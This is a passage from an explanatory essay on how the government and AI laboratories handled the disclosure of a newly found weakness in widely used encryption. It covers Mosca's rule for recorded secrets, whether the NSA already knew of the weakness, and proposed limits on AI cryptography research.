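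The same reasoning applies to naming the algorithms. Suppose naming them raises the monthly chance of an attack to 8% but lets owners finish in five months instead of seven, because they know what to replace first. The chance of an attack before they finish is then about 34%, almost the same as before. The decision depends on how much the names help attackers and owners, and by December 3 attackers had probably already learned most of what they could have learned from the names.

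Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves roughly seven months for the replacement, and most organisations will take longer, so anything that speeds it up is more valuable than the example suggests.

Replacing encryption does nothing for messages that a spy agency has already recorded. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem. If a message must stay secret for x years, replacement takes y years, and a usable attack arrives in z years, then the attacker will read some messages while they still matter if

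x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital needs its records to stay secret for ten years and will take two years to upgrade its encryption, and an attack will arrive in eight. Everything the hospital sends during the upgrade is at risk, because even the earliest of those records will still be sensitive when the attack arrives. Each month of delay in the warning exposes another month of records. Forging a digital signature, by contrast, is useful only while somebody still accepts it, so an owner who replaces the old signatures before the attack arrives loses nothing by having waited.

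Keeping the reports private for months therefore did the most harm to people sending long-lived secrets over old connections. Many newer connections already combine an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method, so an attacker would have to defeat both. Valsorda thought everyone should have been using such a combination by then. The advice to switch had been public for years, so the government can have done only limited harm by not repeating it more urgently in the autumn.

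### Who looks for the next weakness

In Green and Long's terms, a secret weakness in widely used encryption is a clandestine capability. The NSA could use it to read foreign messages until the owners changed their encryption. The agency gave up some of that advantage by warning people. This fits their theory, since a weakness that several laboratories can find is not unique. The United States depends on the same encryption as its rivals, so keeping the weakness for spying would have left Americans exposed to the next country that found it.

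Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew. The agency claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and outsiders know very little about the codes it has broken since the Second World War. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, but this does not settle the question, because the British learned about it from the Americans. If the NSA did know, the laboratories' reports may have forced it to reveal a weakness it had been using. No public evidence supports this, and only people with access to classified records could rule it out.

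According to the Reuters report, the agency is now considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, limit what commercial users can do, and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would be the strictest American restrictions on cryptography since the 1990s, when the programmer Phil Karn could export a book containing encryption code but needed a licence to send the same code abroad on a floppy disk.

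Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research happens and "who sees what when". But the joint statement OpenAI had signed the day before cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Restrictions could reduce the number of people who might leak or steal an attack, and the companies are already changing their models so that customers cannot use them to develop one. But a pause in American research means defenders may not learn about the next weakness until somebody else has found it.

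Giving the NSA a first look would be useful if it had to pass on what it learned by a deadline. Otherwise, the agency could keep a weakness for its own use while everyone else went on relying on the broken encryption. Soghoian suggests briefing independent cryptographers, allowing them to speak, and having NIST instead of the NSA speak publicly for the government. Cryptographers who could discuss which systems were at risk, but not how to attack them, might have settled the disagreement between Prince and Valsorda on the first day.
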